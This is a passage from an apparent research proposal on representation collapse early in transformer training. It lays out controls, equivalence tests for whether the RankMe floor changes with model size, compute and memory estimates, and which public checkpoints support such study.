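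Every task also needs a control with shuffled labels, in which the network sees the same inputs but receives answers from other examples. Shuffling preserves the answer frequencies but destroys any relation between inputs and answers. If the floor is the same with real and shuffled answers, the network can't be collapsing to the dimension of the task. *SADL* (2026), another study of representation collapse, compares effective ranks between training conditions with the same seed and uses resampling to compute a confidence interval for the logarithm of their ratio. The same method would work here, and pairing by seed removes variation that comes only from the starting weights.

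A modular arithmetic test with a single modulus of 23 and one token per remainder would avoid the complications of Billa's mixed moduli and two-digit answers. Inputs from 0 to 229 would give each remainder ten times. Researchers could take the hidden states at the floor, centre them, and check whether positions along the two strongest directions follow cos(2πkx/23) and sin(2πkx/23) for some frequency k, where x is the remainder. Randomly reassigning the remainders would show how good a fit arises by chance, since the best of 11 frequencies will always fit somewhat.

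The networks must not start out collapsed, because that was the main weakness of the earlier test of task dimension. In Gowda and Mittal's experiments, 43.6% of plain fully connected networks stayed in a rank-one state, compared with 8.5% of those with residual connections. Among their image transformers, none of the 24 with residual connections collapsed to rank one, while two of the 24 without them did. Standard transformers with ordinary starting weights are therefore a reasonable choice, but the study should still record RankMe at step 0.

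### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that a single explanation accounts for the floor.

| Change | Task | Size | Settings | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the task dimension from 1 to 6 | Floor rises | No change | No change | No change |
| Shuffle the answers | Floor changes | No change | No change | No change |
| Widen the network under μP, at fixed depth | No change | Floor changes systematically | No change once the network is wide enough | RankMe may rise while stable rank hardly moves |
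| Change the learning rate at fixed size | No change | No change | Floor changes | No change if readings are close together |
| Subtract the average hidden state | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Large change |

Adjusting the task and shuffling the answers can show whether the floor depends on the task or the training settings, which changing the width alone can't do because both explanations allow a constant floor. A network that learns answer frequencies first would have similar floors with real and shuffled answers, and centring would probably raise both.

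Several factors may affect the floor at once, so the analysis should estimate their effects together and include the interaction between task and width. For example, the floor might rise with task dimension in wide networks but not in narrow ones.

Multiplication would also test the method. If a study can't reproduce multiplication's rising floor under Billa's original settings, a flat result for modular arithmetic is weak evidence. If the floor rises under those settings but levels off under μP, the learning-rate rule or the growing depth probably caused much of the rise.

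### A small drift can become large

Billa reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.16 for the modular arithmetic floor across model sizes. The floor is about 2.0, so the standard deviation is about 0.3. The small-model results don't exclude a steady rise of 0.2 dimensions for every tenfold increase in parameters, which by itself would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 across Billa's six sizes.

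Going from 85 million to 100 billion parameters takes slightly more than three tenfold increases. Over that range, the same drift would raise a floor of 2.0 by about 0.6, to 2.6. A researcher could easily mistake the drift for noise in the small models, yet it would put the large model's floor about 30% above the prediction.

### Testing for a flat slope

The simplest model of the trend is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

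log₁₀ F = a + b log₁₀ N

Here F is the floor, N is the number of parameters, and b is the slope. The floor changes by a factor of 10ᵇ for each tenfold increase in N, so it is constant when b = 0. If the floor rises from 2.0 to 2.2 over a tenfold increase in N, b is 0.041.

The usual significance test assumes that b is zero and looks for evidence against it. A small or noisy study will often find none, even if the floor does depend on size. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that b is close to zero. Researchers choose a margin around zero before training any models, and conclude that the floor is approximately constant only if the 90% confidence interval for b lies entirely within that margin. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

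A margin of ±0.03 would allow the floor to change by about 7% per tenfold increase, which excludes a drift of 0.2 on a floor of two. Billa's data couldn't pass this test, because six floors with a coefficient of variation of 0.16 would give an interval of about ±0.075 even if the fitted slope were zero.

The seven widths in the proposed study cover a much larger range. If the floor varies by 16% between runs of the same size, then with five seeds per width, a floor that is truly constant across widths would pass the test in slightly more than 80% of studies. The real variation between seeds may be larger or smaller, so researchers should measure it in a pilot with small models before choosing the number of seeds.

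For multiplication, Billa reports a coefficient of variation of 0.35 in the main text and 0.42 in an appendix. If a steady rise caused all of that spread, the slope would be about 0.15 or more, at least five times the margin, so the study should detect it easily.

A single straight-line fit could also miss a change in slope. The floor might rise up to a width of 1,000 and stay constant afterwards, or start to rise only in the largest models. Researchers should plot the floor at every width and estimate the slope for the wider half separately. In the width series, the number of parameters grows with the square of width, so the slope against width is twice the slope against parameters. They should also estimate a separate slope for the depth series, because the effects of width and depth could cancel in a combined fit.

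The same runs could test Billa's hundredfold prediction. At fixed depth, a hundredfold difference in parameters is a tenfold difference in width, so the RankMe curve for a model with a width of 8,192 would have to be predicted from a model with a width of about 820. Researchers should publish the predicted curve before training the large model, and count it as a success only if it is clearly more accurate than assuming a typical percentage fall from step 0.

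### The arithmetic is cheap, but memory is a constraint

A common estimate is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because each parameter is used in about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The collapse takes about 1,000 steps, which is 1.28 million tokens at 64 examples of 20 tokens per step. Training a model with 10 billion parameters for that long would therefore take about 7.7 × 10¹⁶ operations.

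The table assumes an accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which is typical for the Adam optimiser. Those bytes hold the weight, its gradient, a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, and its floors occur by step 256.

| Run | Tokens | Operations | Time on one accelerator | Memory before activations |
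|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B parameters, short symbolic tasks | 1.3M | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes | 160 GB |
| 100B parameters, short symbolic tasks | 1.3M | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 32 minutes | 1.6 TB |
| 12B parameters, first 256 steps of Pythia | 537M | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 27 hours | 192 GB |
| 100B parameters, same text | 537M | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 days | 1.6 TB |

The times only express the amount of arithmetic, since none of these models fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. The 10B model needs at least two accelerators to hold its training state, and probably four in practice. The 100B model needs at least 20. Billa used a graphics card with 24 GB, which by the same calculation could train a model with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

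The whole study would still need little compute. Its 13 tasks might be modular arithmetic, multiplication, eight versions of the adjustable task (four dimensions at two levels of difficulty) and three shuffled controls. Training all 12 models on each task with five seeds would take 780 runs, but the computation itself would take only about five accelerator-hours. Billa's experiments took about 231 hours on a slower card, including 146 hours for linear probes.

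The actual training time will be longer because, with only 1,280 tokens per step, an accelerator spends much of its time moving weights and updating the optimiser, and splitting the model across several machines adds communication. Tenfold overhead would bring the total to about two days. Wide or very deep models may also be unstable and require further runs to find a workable learning rate.

The biggest uncertainty is how long the collapse will last. If RankMe reaches its minimum later in larger models, 1,000 steps may not be enough, so each run should continue until RankMe has clearly started to recover. Confirming that the network eventually learns the task would take longer still. A 10B model would need about 50 minutes of computation to run the 16,000 steps that Billa's smallest model needed for the hardest level of modular arithmetic.

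### What public checkpoints allow

If developers released checkpoints from the first few hundred steps, researchers can study models trained on text without training any themselves, but few developers did.

| Models | Sizes | Early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000 |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, ten seeds each | Same as Pythia |
| GPT-2 small | 124M | Include steps 0, 10, 50, 100, 150, 200, 500 and 1,000 |
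| OLMo-2 7B | 7B | Steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B | Nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | First intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps |
| Tri | 0.5B to 70B | Coarse intervals |

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs for each of Pythia's five smallest models, bringing the total to 50. These are the best public data for measuring how much the floor varies between seeds in language models. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so the runs show the combined effect of the two.

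van der Wal and colleagues also trained linear probes for seven language tasks and found that the probes changed direction in similar ways over training at all five sizes. That is some evidence that small models can predict the course of representation learning in larger ones, though it doesn't involve RankMe. Two of the ten runs at 410M had sudden spikes in their loss, so an analysis of floors needs a rule for unusual runs before anyone looks at the results. The runs also use the standard version of Pythia's training corpus, whereas Billa analysed models trained on a version with duplicates removed. Their variation is therefore a close guide to the uncertainty in Billa's floors, but not an exact one.

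The fifty runs and Pythia's five larger models could support a first slope test. If floors vary by 16% between seeds, the 90% interval for the slope would be about ±0.023, which fits within the ±0.03 margin only if the estimated slope is very close to zero. The five larger models strongly influence the slope because they are at the end of the size range, but each has only one seed. Pythia's learning rate also changes with size, so even a clearly flat slope wouldn't show that size has no effect.

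The GPT-2 checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) cover steps 50 to 200 better than Pythia's do. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 runs from 2021, at 124 million and 355 million parameters, with 600 intermediate checkpoints each. These runs could show how much of the minimum Pythia misses because its checkpoints are farther apart, but not whether the floor persists in large models.

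Newer releases mostly provide checkpoints from later in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose models partly for their relatively dense checkpoints, including OLMo-2 at up to 13 billion parameters. It sampled them about once every 20 billion tokens, but Pythia's entire collapse takes place within the first 0.54 billion. Open Source For You's *Trilion Labs First To Open Source Full Checkpoints* (September 2025) reported the first release of full intermediate checkpoints for a model with 70 billion parameters. That release, Trillion Labs' *Intermediate Checkpoints Release*, also covers models with 0.5, 1.9 and 7 billion parameters. He and colleagues rejected the series for their study because its checkpoints were too far apart. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* has 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token, and is one of just three checkpoints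 from one training run.

Better data on Pythia's floors would require repeating only the start of training. Pythia's training data are public in their original order, and He and colleagues used the first 10 billion tokens for their 31M models. Each run took about 21 hours on one graphics card, so the part that covers the collapse would take about an hour. Repeating the first 256 steps of the 2.8B model would take about six accelerator-hours of arithmetic. Measuring dimensionality every few steps, with several seeds, would show whether the differences Billa found between Pythia's floors are real.

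### The largest models that outsiders can test

Pythia 12B is the largest language model in the table that has checkpoints from before and throughout the collapse. Outsiders can study larger models by training new ones on short symbolic tasks. A machine with eight 80 GB accelerators can in principle hold the training state of a model with 40 billion parameters, or perhaps 30 billion once activations are also stored. A group with a few dozen accelerators could train a 100B model, since the training would be brief.

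Training a very large transformer on modular arithmetic could show whether the task still has a floor of two, but not how far representations collapsed in a company's own model, trained on private data with an undisclosed architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Researchers can't recover this from the finished model either, because its hidden states don't show how low RankMe fell in the first few hundred training steps.

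Only the developer of a closed model could check whether the floor persists in it, either from saved early checkpoints or by recording the hidden states during its next training run. Passing 100 short examples through the network every few steps would add almost no compute to training. The developer could publish the singular values without releasing the weights or the data. If it also trained smaller models by the same recipe, it could run the hundredfold prediction test at a scale that outsiders can't reach. It would probably have only one run at the largest size, though, so it would still have to estimate random variation from the smaller models.
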